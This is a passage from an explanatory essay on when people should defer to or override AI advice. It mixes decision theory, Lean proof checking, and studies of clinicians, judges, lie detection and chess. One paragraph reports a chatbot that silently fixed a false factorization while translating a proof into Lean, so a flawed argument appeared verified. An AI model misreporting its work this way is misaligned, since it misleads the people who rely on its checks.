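Both are calibrated. The AI gives 90% to "no" on 30 leases and is right on 27, and the tenant gives 75% to "yes" on 4 leases and is right on 3. If she follows the more confident judge, she takes the AI's answer on the three leases in the middle row and gets them wrong. The AI alone would also get 3 wrong, and she alone would get 1 wrong. In a second batch of 31 leases, the roles are swapped. Over all 62 leases, the AI makes 4 mistakes, the tenant makes 4, and following the more confident judge produces 6.

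This can happen even when one judge is better than the other. With one copy of the first batch and three of the second, the AI makes 6 mistakes on 124 leases, the tenant makes 10 and the rule makes 12.

The AI's 90% confidence is accurate on average over 30 leases, but the AI is never right on the leases where the tenant leans the other way without being certain. Peng and colleagues note that a judge's prediction is generally no longer calibrated once one takes the other judges' predictions into account. Someone who had studied the AI's and the tenant's judgements together on these leases would follow whichever was less confident when neither was certain, and would get all 62 right. That rule would do badly almost anywhere else.

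This is consistent with the Bayesian calculations, because they start with more information. In the running example the errors are independent, and the table of overlapping mistakes gives the overlap. Peng and colleagues assume that nobody knows how the judges' errors are related and ask for a rule that works regardless. They point out that successful methods of combining judgments rely either on independence, as in Condorcet's theorem that a majority of better-than-chance jurors beats a single juror, or on data about how the judges behave together. They think independence can't be guaranteed for a human and an AI, so the data are needed.

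The tenant's rule for herself and three friends raised her accuracy from 95% to 95.4% when all four made independent mistakes. But if all four copied their answers from the same neighbor, who is right 70% of the time, they will always be unanimous. She will then override the AI whenever the neighbor disagrees with it, and her accuracy will fall to 70%.

Preemptionists might welcome the theorem, since they recommend always following the same judge, but it gives no reason to choose the AI over the tenant. Always following the tenant also guarantees doing no worse than the worst judge, because she is one of the judges. One needs the success rates to choose the AI. The theorem also covers only verdicts, and for those a total-evidence theorist already recommends following the AI in the running example. Credences are different. Peng and colleagues note that if one grades probabilities by squared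 error, as the Brier score does, a plain average of the judges' probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst judge.

The exception for certainty leaves some room for collaboration. If a calibrated judge is completely certain, she is always right, so it is safe to follow her. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility for a decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. High confidence isn't enough to justify an override, as the AI's 90% shows. A person's feeling of certainty is calibrated only if she is never wrong when she has it.

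### Two advisers that disagree

Suppose the tenant consults a second AI, which is also right 95% of the time, and it answers that she may sublet. She can't adopt both AIs' credences, since the first supports 0.95 for "no subletting" and the second supports 0.05. Jäger distinguishes an *ultimate* authority, who has no superiors, from a *unique* one, who has no equals either. At best, her AIs are both ultimate authorities, so neither takes precedence.

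A natural compromise is to defer to each adviser when she has heard only that one, and to take an average when she has heard both. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that this is impossible. He imagines two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, and someone who wants the following:

- If she hears only Al's forecast, her credence in rain should equal it.
- If she hears only Bert's, her credence should equal that.
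- If she hears both, her credence should be a weighted average of the two, with fixed weights.

No one whose credences obey the laws of probability can satisfy all three, unless she is certain that Al and Bert will never disagree.

Suppose each forecaster will say either 1/3 or 2/3, and she hears Al say 2/3. By the first condition, her credence should be 2/3. But Bert might say 1/3, which would lower her credence to the average of the two, and nothing he can say would raise it. So on average she expects to end up below 2/3, and her credence should already be lower.

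The general proof uses the same idea. Let *A* and *B* be the two forecasts, E an expected value, and α and β the weights, which add up to 1. If Al's forecast is *a*, the conditions require *a* = α*a* + βE(*B* | *A* = *a*), so the forecast she expects from Bert must also be *a*. The same holds the other way round. Therefore E(*AB*) = E(*A*²) = E(*B*²), so E((*A* − *B*)²) = E(*A*²) − 2E(*AB*) + E(*B*²) = 0. The average squared difference between the forecasts is zero, so they never differ.

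Gallow sees two ways to avoid the problem. Someone consulting both forecasters could defer to neither individually, so that when Al says 1/3 she stays somewhat closer to one half because Bert may say something else. Or she could rank them and always follow Al when they differ, but this doesn't help with two equally good AIs. Gallow thinks it implausible to deny that her credence should be *x* if both forecasters say *x*.

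That denial is correct for the tenant's AIs if their errors are independent. After the first AI's answer, she is at 0.95. If the second agrees, the odds rise to 361:1 and she should be at 0.997. If it disagrees, she should be at 0.5. She expects agreement 90.5% of the time, so the average is still 0.95, and she can defer to whichever AI she hears first. Al and Bert are different because they discuss their forecasts beforehand, so their agreement means less. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's result to more ways of combining opinions. One way around it that they consider is to use "nonconvex" methods, whose result can lie outside the range of the experts' opinions, as 0.997 does here. They also see a conceptual problem in Gallow's conditions, which make trust in one expert depend on features of the other.

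Constantin and Grundmann think the tenant should suspend judgment when two equal authorities disagree, and they count this in favor of preemption. They argue that a total-evidence theorist could explain it only by saying that the disagreement shows the whole field is untrustworthy. Against that explanation, they imagine someone who hears two authorities disagree and knows that most authorities agree on the question, but not which side the majority takes. They think she should still suspend judgment, even though the field is trustworthy.

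A total-evidence theorist has a simpler explanation, which is that two equally strong pieces of evidence on opposite sides cancel out. But the tenant has a third piece of evidence, her own "yes". Once the two AIs' answers cancel out, the odds are back to 1:1, and her "yes" raises them to 7:3. So the weakest of the three judgements determines the result, and her credence that she may sublet should be 0.70.

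That figure is probably too high, because two good advisers are more likely to disagree about a hard lease, and the tenant is worse at those too. Suppose one lease in ten is hard. Each AI is right on 68% of the hard leases and 98% of the others, and the tenant is right on 52% and 72%, so their overall success rates are still 95% and 70%. When the AIs disagree, the lease is hard more than half the time, and she is right only 61% of the time.

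Even so, 61% is better than chance. Constantin and Grundmann would have her suspend judgment, presumably because both AIs still read leases much better than she does, even though one of them is wrong about this one. A total-evidence theorist would tell her that she is probably allowed to sublet. The two views gave her the same verdict when she had only one AI to ask.

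## When does independent checking add information?

In the running example, with one AI and two possible answers, the tenant's own reading never changes her verdict. It only raises her credence in the AI's answer from 0.95 to 0.98 if she agrees, or lowers it to 0.89 if she disagrees. Since reading a lease takes time, checking is worthwhile only if some result would lead her to act differently. Whether any result would do so depends on what she can do, what she knows and how she checks.

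### Good's theorem

In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never lowers her expected payoff by looking at free evidence before she decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

Suppose the tenant has to choose one of several acts, A₁ to Aₙ. Let the Sᵢ be the situations she might be in, such as having a lease that forbids subletting or one that allows it. Let U(Aⱼ, Sᵢ) be the payoff of an act in a situation. If she decides now, the most she can expect is

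maxⱼ Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ) U(Aⱼ, Sᵢ).

If she first makes an observation with possible results Eₖ, she can pick the best act for each result, and can expect

Σₖ Pr(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ | Eₖ) U(Aⱼ, Sᵢ).

Making the observation never lowers her expected payoff. If she looked and then did what she would have done anyway, her payoff averaged over the possible results would be the same as if she had not looked, because her credences after looking average out to her credences before. But she can switch to another act, so her average payoff rises if some result makes another act better, and otherwise stays the same. The tenant gains nothing as long as she must act on one answer or the other and both mistakes are equally bad.

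Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free and that making it doesn't change the situation. Asking the landlord whether the tenant may sublet doesn't qualify, because the question might prompt him to forbid it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the presuppositions of the proof. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to uncertain information, such as the tenant's impression that "occupants" probably includes lodgers.

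The condition real people will find hardest to meet is weighing the evidence correctly. A tenant who reads her lease and then overrides the AI at random would do better to defer to it without reading the lease. So the theorem favors the total-evidence view for ideal reasoners, but a preemptionist can accept the proof and still doubt that it is a good guide for people who give their own opinions too much weight.

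### When the user can hold back

Often the tenant can also hold back, for example by not advertising the room until she has seen a lawyer. This is the practical counterpart of suspending judgment and can be scored in the same way. Suppose acting on a right answer scores 1, acting on a wrong one scores −12, and holding back scores 0. She then averages 0.35 per question if she always acts on the AI's answer (0.95 − 0.05 × 12), and 0.485 if she acts only when her own reading agrees with it (0.665 − 0.015 × 12).

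At these stakes, acting is better than holding back only if her credence is above 12/13, or about 0.923. The AI's answer alone gets her to 0.95, which is enough to act on, but when she disagrees with it, the correct credence is 0.89, so holding back is better.

Preemption loses points in this case. A preemptionist acts on the AI's answer in all 320 disagreements, gaining 285 points and losing 420. The gap between 0.95 and 0.89 barely affected the Brier score, but it matters a lot when the threshold for acting lies between the two.

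The benefit depends on the stakes. The last column of the table compares the best she can do with and without reading the lease. Without reading it, her best choice may be never to act.

| Penalty for acting wrongly | Always follow the AI | Act only on agreement | Gain from reading, weighed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.485 | 0.135 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
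| 30 | −0.55 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 50 | −1.55 | −0.085 | 0 |

With a penalty of 5, she should act on the AI's answer even when she disagrees with it. If she holds back on those questions, she loses 0.11 per question, even if reading the lease took no effort. With a penalty of 50, she shouldn't act even when they agree. Reading helps most at a penalty of 19, where the AI's answer alone makes acting and holding back equally good. If reading takes effort, she should subtract that from the benefit. At a penalty of 12, reading is worthwhile only if she values the effort at less than 0.135, about a seventh of the value of a right act.

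These gains also depend on how many of the AI's mistakes she shares. At a penalty of 12, acting only on agreement is worse than always following the AI if she shares more than about 55% of those mistakes.

Earlier, she treated every share of the AI's mistakes between 30% and 100% as equally likely. Suppose instead that she has no idea how many she shares and judges each option by its worst case. If she reads the lease and disagrees with the AI, she will hold back, since her credence in its answer might be only 0.89. But if she shares all of its mistakes, this policy averages 0.10, while following the AI without reading averages 0.35. Judging by the worst case beforehand, she would therefore rather not read the lease, even for free. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show more generally that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible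 decision theories available for them. One could take this as a reason to distrust those decision theories, since it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.

### Evidence the AI lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known kind of case in which independent checking adds information in a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the prediction, however good the formula's record is, because the formula does not account for broken legs. Researchers now use "broken leg" for any case in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error.

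The tenant has a broken-leg case if she knows that the lease she gave the AI expired in March and that she has since signed a different one, but not if she only has a hunch about the word "occupants". The odds that the AI's answer is right start at 19 to 1, so to reverse her verdict she needs evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. For her ordinary reading of the lease, that ratio is only 2.3. For a new lease that clearly permits subletting, it could easily be more than 19.

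However, people may think they have found a broken leg when they haven't. Suppose that on 10 leases in 1,000 she knows a decisive fact that the AI lacks, that the AI gets all ten wrong, and that she notices eight of them. Overriding it on those eight gets her eight more right answers. But the AI is right on about 96% of the other 990 leases. If she wrongly imagines a decisive fact on just nine of those and overrides the AI, she loses slightly more right answers than she gained. It is safer to give the AI the fact and ask again, if she can.

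Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, formally define Meehl's idea. Their definition requires the human to be right in some cases where the algorithm is wrong, both when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no". This requirement is much weaker than what Meehl had in mind. Someone who answers by tossing a coin meets it, because the coin will sometimes give the right answer when the algorithm is wrong.

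### Choosing which disagreements to override

Campagner and colleagues' main result is a stricter condition, which they call *Human Correction*. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the user, and the user keeps any answer on which the two agree. They prove that the pair is then more accurate than the AI alone if and only if the user's overrides are right more than half the time.

The pair's final answers differ from the AI's only where the user overrides it. Each right override turns one of the AI's mistakes into a correct answer, and each wrong one does the opposite. So the pair's score is the AI's score plus the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones.

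The tenant's overrides need to be right more than half the time, but random overrides in the running example are right only 11% of the time. To do better, she needs some sign of when she is right. She is right on 35 of the disagreements and wrong on 285, so the sign has to be more than 285/35, or about 8.1, times as common when she is right as when she is wrong. If the sign is a feeling of certainty and she has it on 28 of the 35, she must have it on fewer than 28 of the 285, or less than one in ten. Clinicians often fail this test. Among the clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues examined, Human Correction failed in all four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

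She may do better if she decides when to override the AI by the kind of lease rather than by how certain she feels. Suppose that 40 leases in 1,000 have handwritten changes, and that the AI is right on only half of these while she is right on 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 20 of the 40, and she is right on 16 of those. If she overrides the AI only on those 20, the pair is right on 96.2% of the 1,000 leases. To do this, she needs a record of how accurate she and the AI have each been on handwritten leases.

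This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues because the theorem covers fixed rules that use only the judges' probabilities, and the tenant's rule also uses the kind of lease. Peng and colleagues connect their theorem to other researchers' finding that a human and an algorithm can complement each other exactly when each has an advantage on some part of the questions. They add that one can't generally find those parts from the two judges' probabilities alone.

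The one-half threshold applies only to questions with two options where all mistakes are equally bad. With more options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, which changes nothing, so overrides only need to be right more often than the answers they replace. If acting wrongly would lose the tenant 12 times what acting rightly would gain her, and she could hold back instead, she should act on her own answer only if such overrides are right more than 92% of the time. Her overrides on the handwritten leases are right 80% of the time, so with these stakes they would be a reason to see a lawyer rather than to act.

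### Checking by a different method

A check can be very informative even if the checker couldn't have answered the question. Few people could quickly work out which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 7,387. If an AI answers 83 and 89, anyone who can multiply can confirm it.

Suppose a test catches 90% of the AI's wrong answers and rejects 1% of its right ones. Of 950 right answers, about 940 pass, and of 50 wrong answers, 5 pass, so an answer that passes is right about 99.5% of the time. An answer that fails is wrong about 83% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, whereas the tenant's agreement multiplies them by only 7/3. If a wrong act loses her 12 and she acts only on answers that pass, she averages 0.88 per question, compared with 0.485 if she acts only when her own reading agrees with the AI's answer.

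But when a question has many possible answers, the test can't suggest one, while the tenant's reading is right 70% of the time. The test is still a much better check, because the quality of a check depends on how differently it responds to right and wrong answers.

The tenant has a test of this kind if the AI quotes the clause it relies on. If it quotes a ban on subletting from page nine, she can check whether the words are there, which takes no legal skill. A preemptionist can also welcome this check, because the tenant can read what is printed on a page about as reliably as the AI can.

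However, this test catches invented clauses, not misread ones. If a fifth of the AI's mistakes involve invented clauses, and the test catches all of those, a pass raises her credence only from 0.95 to about 0.96. She needs to know what sort of mistakes the AI makes to judge how much a pass should raise her credence.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has an unusually strong test of this kind. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a small program can check every step. That program doesn't find proofs, but it rejects proofs with gaps.

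On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it is providing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

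The other results may lack a Lean proof only because nobody has produced one yet, so the lack of one doesn't count as a failed test. But these results are less likely to be right than the collection as a whole. Suppose the model were right on 95% of its results, as in the running example, and no wrong result had a Lean proof. The wrong 5% would then all be among the 58% without a proof, and only about 91% of those would be right. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain issues.

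Problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* cites Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, as reporting that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October and revised 14 others. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, which were related. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error.

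Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Liu helped present OSVerify as one of his group's own systems, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

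### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean checks the formal proof, and someone has to translate the written mathematics into that form. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how an AI translator can make a bad argument look verified. They gave a chatbot the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof they supplied rests on a false factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it silently corrected the factorization and returned a valid proof. So Lean accepted the theorem, although the written argument for it was wrong.

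Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the written proof bounds certain quantities using four additional derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker statement. They don't claim the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

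This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to believe the theorem, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is an excellent reason to believe it, regardless of the paper's argument. But as in the tenant's case, the check supports the conclusion without supporting the argument given for it, so it is no reason to rely on the paper's lemmas or reuse its method.

The more serious risk is that the formal statement isn't the one people had in mind. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorem statements that were translated by hand and reviewed. An audit using AI systems then found errors in 11 of the translations, which were corrected before release. In FormalConjectures, another collection of formalised statements, contributors had made 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements.

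A Lean proof leaves people much less to check. The Lean certificate for one of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes results runs to about 230,000 lines, according to Liu, and nobody has to follow them all to trust the theorem. But someone who understands the subject still has to check that the final theorem and the definitions it uses mean what they should, which critics have disputed in this case.

### Checks that add little

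Some ways of checking, such as reading the lease after seeing the AI's answer, feel like a second opinion but hardly change the odds. The running example assumes that the tenant forms her view independently. Suppose instead that she sees the AI's answer first and adopts it on half of the questions. She will now agree with 85% of the AI's right answers and 65% of its mistakes, so her agreement raises her credence to only 0.96, instead of 0.98. Her disagreement is still as strong a sign that the AI is wrong, but she catches only half as many of its mistakes. With a penalty of 12, the gain from reading also falls by half, from 0.135 to about 0.07 per question.

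The remedy takes little effort. Campagner and colleagues mention designs that make users record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and the tenant can do this with pen and paper.

Asking the same model again is another weak check. Suppose, as before, that 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes come from leases whose wording misleads it every time, and that the other 20 are random slips. Asking again can expose the slips, but the AI will give the same wrong answer on the 30 misleading leases. However often she asks, she can't get above 97%, whereas a single independent test got her to 99.5%.

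Even a model from another company may miss the same errors if it checks in the same way. Liu describes twelve rounds of review in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and an agent running GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory proof. OSVerify then found one, although it was running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses a different method, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. This is a single case, reported by someone with a stake in OSVerify, but it is what one would expect if repeated reviews tend to miss the same errors.

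Finally, the tenant may ask the AI to explain its answer and find the explanation convincing. That is good evidence only if she would be less likely to be convinced when the AI is wrong. Suppose she finds its arguments convincing on 95% of the questions it gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. Being convinced then raises her credence from 0.95 to only 0.953. Being unconvinced changes it more, lowering it to 0.905, which is below the 0.923 she needs to act when a mistake costs 12. Campagner and colleagues cite a growing literature on the risk that explanations increase deference because they are persuasive.

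An explanation is more useful if it contains something she can test. The false factorization of p(x) looks like any other line of algebra, and a rusty reader may accept it. But if she substitutes x = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factorized version equals −1.

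## What happens when people overrule a more accurate system?

The tenant's overrides improve her record only if they are right more than half the time. Researchers have tested whether clinicians, judges, chess players and others manage this. In most of these studies, the AI was only a little more accurate than the people, so their overrides had a better chance of being right than the tenant's.

### Clinicians who answered first

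Campagner and colleagues apply their condition on overrides to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision, so the records include their judgment before the AI could influence it. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals read ECGs, and seven orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. Another 274 medical professionals judged three kinds of endoscopy recordings, and 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions.

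The table shows how accurate each party was and how often the overrides were right. The last column gives the share that would have been right if the clinicians had kept their own answer in every disagreement.

| Data set | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right | If they had always overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) | 44% |
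| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 32% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) | 32% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) | 43% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) | 55% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) | 52% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) | 58% |

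In all seven data sets, the clinicians were more accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before. But they ended up more accurate than the AI in only three, and in those three they had already been more accurate before seeing its answer. Their lead was small for the spinal X-rays, with 227 correct readings out of 288 to the AI's 224. In the other four data sets, the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's answer every time.

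They had some skill at choosing when to override, since the success rate of their overrides was above the figure in the last column of every row. The difference was small for the knee scans (46% against 44%) and large for the X-rays (83% against 52%). In the four data sets where the AI was better, their overrides were still right no more than half the time.

These four failures seem to have happened because clinicians relied on the AI too little rather than too much. Across the four data sets, they rejected the AI's right answer in favor of their own wrong one 1,339 times, and gave up their own right answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. With the knee scans, they kept their own answer in 87% of the disagreements. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it so much that they stop correcting its mistakes.

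Campagner and colleagues offer these data as illustrations, not as a controlled test. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, including all four that were more accurate than the clinicians. The two real systems read the spinal X-rays and the colorectal clips. The X-ray result, the most impressive in the table, comes from seven people looking at 12 images. These seven sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one even when the AI agreed with them, which suggests that some of their changes were noise.

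### From augmentation to synergy

*Augmentation* means that a person does better with the AI than without it, and *synergy* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The clinicians achieved augmentation seven times and synergy three times. A 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern. On average, it found augmentation but not synergy, according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research.

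In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, and people overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so the advice was wrong in about 32% of their overrides. If they had overridden it at random, it would have been wrong in 25%.

In one of the experiment's conditions, people followed 67.8% of the AI's right advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice. The second group decided correctly whether to follow the AI in 67% of trials, against 62% for the first, but only because it followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. It was no better at telling right advice from wrong. Both groups would have done better by following the AI every time, since its advice was right in 75% of trials.

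People also hold on to their own opinions when they estimate quantities. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 people made a forecast, received numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. In the rounds with advice from two AI sources, they gave their first forecast roughly a third of the weight. That would be about right for someone whose errors are 1.4 times as large as the errors in the advice and unrelated to them. In the rent example, the tenant's estimate should get only a tenth of the weight. If she gave it a third, her typical error would be about £12, compared with £10 if she copied the AI.

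### Clinicians' habits with a 95% adviser

The gaps in these studies are small. The largest in the clinical data, for the ECGs, is 11 percentage points, while the tenant is 25 points behind her AI. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) can be used to estimate how she would do if she treated advice as the clinicians did. The formula uses the success rates, how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right and they are wrong, and how often they switch when they are right and the AI is wrong.

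The clinicians reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in 16% of the cases where only the AI was right and 9% of the cases where only they were right. In the running example, the tenant and the AI are both right on 665 questions in 1,000. If she switched at the same rates as these clinicians, she would also get 46 of the 285 questions that only the AI had right and keep 32 of the 35 that only she had right, for a total of 743. If she switched at the rates of the orthopedists reading X-rays, which were 81% and 10%, she would get about 927. The rates in the other five data sets would give her a total between these two. All of these totals are below the 950 she would get by always adopting the AI's answer.

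This calculation may be unfair to the clinicians. They would probably defer more to an adviser they knew was right 95% of the time, and the AI in the X-ray study was no better than they were.

*Beyond AI advice* compares AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. If all three are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the arrangement is right almost 90% of the time. In the running example, with a second reader who is also right 70% of the time, it is right on 889 questions in 1,000, which is worse than the AI alone. So the arrangement can help when the judges have similar ability but lower accuracy when one is much better. *Beyond AI advice* finds that when the AI is the better judge, people who readily accept its advice can be right more often than this arrangement, even if they are poor at spotting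 the AI's mistakes.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores and conclude that they have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often override the scores. In the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the scores' recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores.

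However, that trial provides little evidence about overruling a more accurate system. One of its two analyses also compared the tool with judges working alone and found that the tool misclassified defendants more often, so someone who ignores a tool like that may not be making a mistake.

The best evidence on overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic city where the tool usually did better than the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, because a lenient judge releases more risky people than a strict one even if both are equally good at predicting who will misbehave. The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and the judges differed in leniency, so the researchers could estimate the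 missing outcomes from defendants whom other judges had released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the tool, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so that group is about six people.

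Those six or so judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, for similar defendants, and used the information the tool had in much the same way. They had similar years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the tool didn't. The less successful judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race.

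These judges had something like Meehl's broken leg, a relevant fact that the tool could not take into account. Such facts are common because this kind of tool only adds up points for a short list of items such as age and criminal record. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That left a lot of room for improvement, yet most of the judges made things worse when they overruled the tool. An AI that has read the whole file leaves its user fewer facts to add.

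Part of the problem is that people judge inconsistently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model to imitate judges' release decisions. The model had no information about which defendants went on to offend, yet its decisions led to less crime than the judges' own. Presumably it learned the judges' general habits without their lapses on particular days.

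### Lie detection

The gap was much wider in an experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). Its 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and judged whether the writer was lying. With each account they saw the verdict of a fictitious AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and made its verdicts right at those rates. Earlier meta-analyses had found that laypeople detect lies at about chance level.

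The researchers scored each set of judgments by the chance that a randomly chosen true account was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The better AI scored 0.90 on its own, and the people who had its advice scored 0.76. People who had the worse AI's advice scored 0.57 and that AI scored 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Preemptionists and total-evidence theorists agree that someone who can only guess should follow a reliable adviser, so the participants with the better AI should almost always have followed it. They didn't, partly because they overrated themselves. On a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better), people who knew that the AI was 89% accurate answered about 6 on average. Those who rated themselves higher departed further from its judgments.

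Participants were especially reluctant to accept the AI's verdicts of "lie". With the better AI, they moved these verdicts an average of 17 points out of 100 toward "true", but moved its verdicts of "true" only 3 points toward "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that accusing someone of lying has a social cost. They also found that people departed more from the AI when it was more confident. This may be partly because people answered with a slider that started at the midpoint. Someone who ignores the AI and leaves the slider near the middle will be furthest from the AI when it is most confident.

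Every participant received £1.80 regardless of accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people do when mistakes have serious consequences. Still, Loconte and colleagues describe a similar 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere that found an even larger drop in accuracy. An algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

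### Chess players with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that are far better than they are. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". When the machine's move is nearly always the better one, a person has far more chances to spoil it than to improve it. This is an argument rather than a measurement. The running example has the same structure, since an override can help only on the 50 questions the AI gets wrong and can do harm on the other 950.

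Engines used to be less dominant. Between 2005 and 2008, eight large "freestyle" tournaments let people use any programs they liked, and these teams of people and programs became known as *centaurs*. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine, released in 2013, to compare 850 performances from those tournaments with about as many by computers playing without human help in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The result was close, and both measures assume that the later engine's evaluations are a good standard.

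Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed the same players through three kinds of tournament. In ordinary chess, stronger players got better results. In centaur chess, and in engine chess, where people choose and tune programs that then play by themselves, skill at ordinary chess no longer predicted success. Some people were consistently better at selecting, adjusting and working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at chess.

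In centaur chess, the human's main job was often to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that engines then became so strong that choosing between them stopped making sense for years. The choice mattered again once there were strong engines that worked on quite different principles, but a program now makes it.

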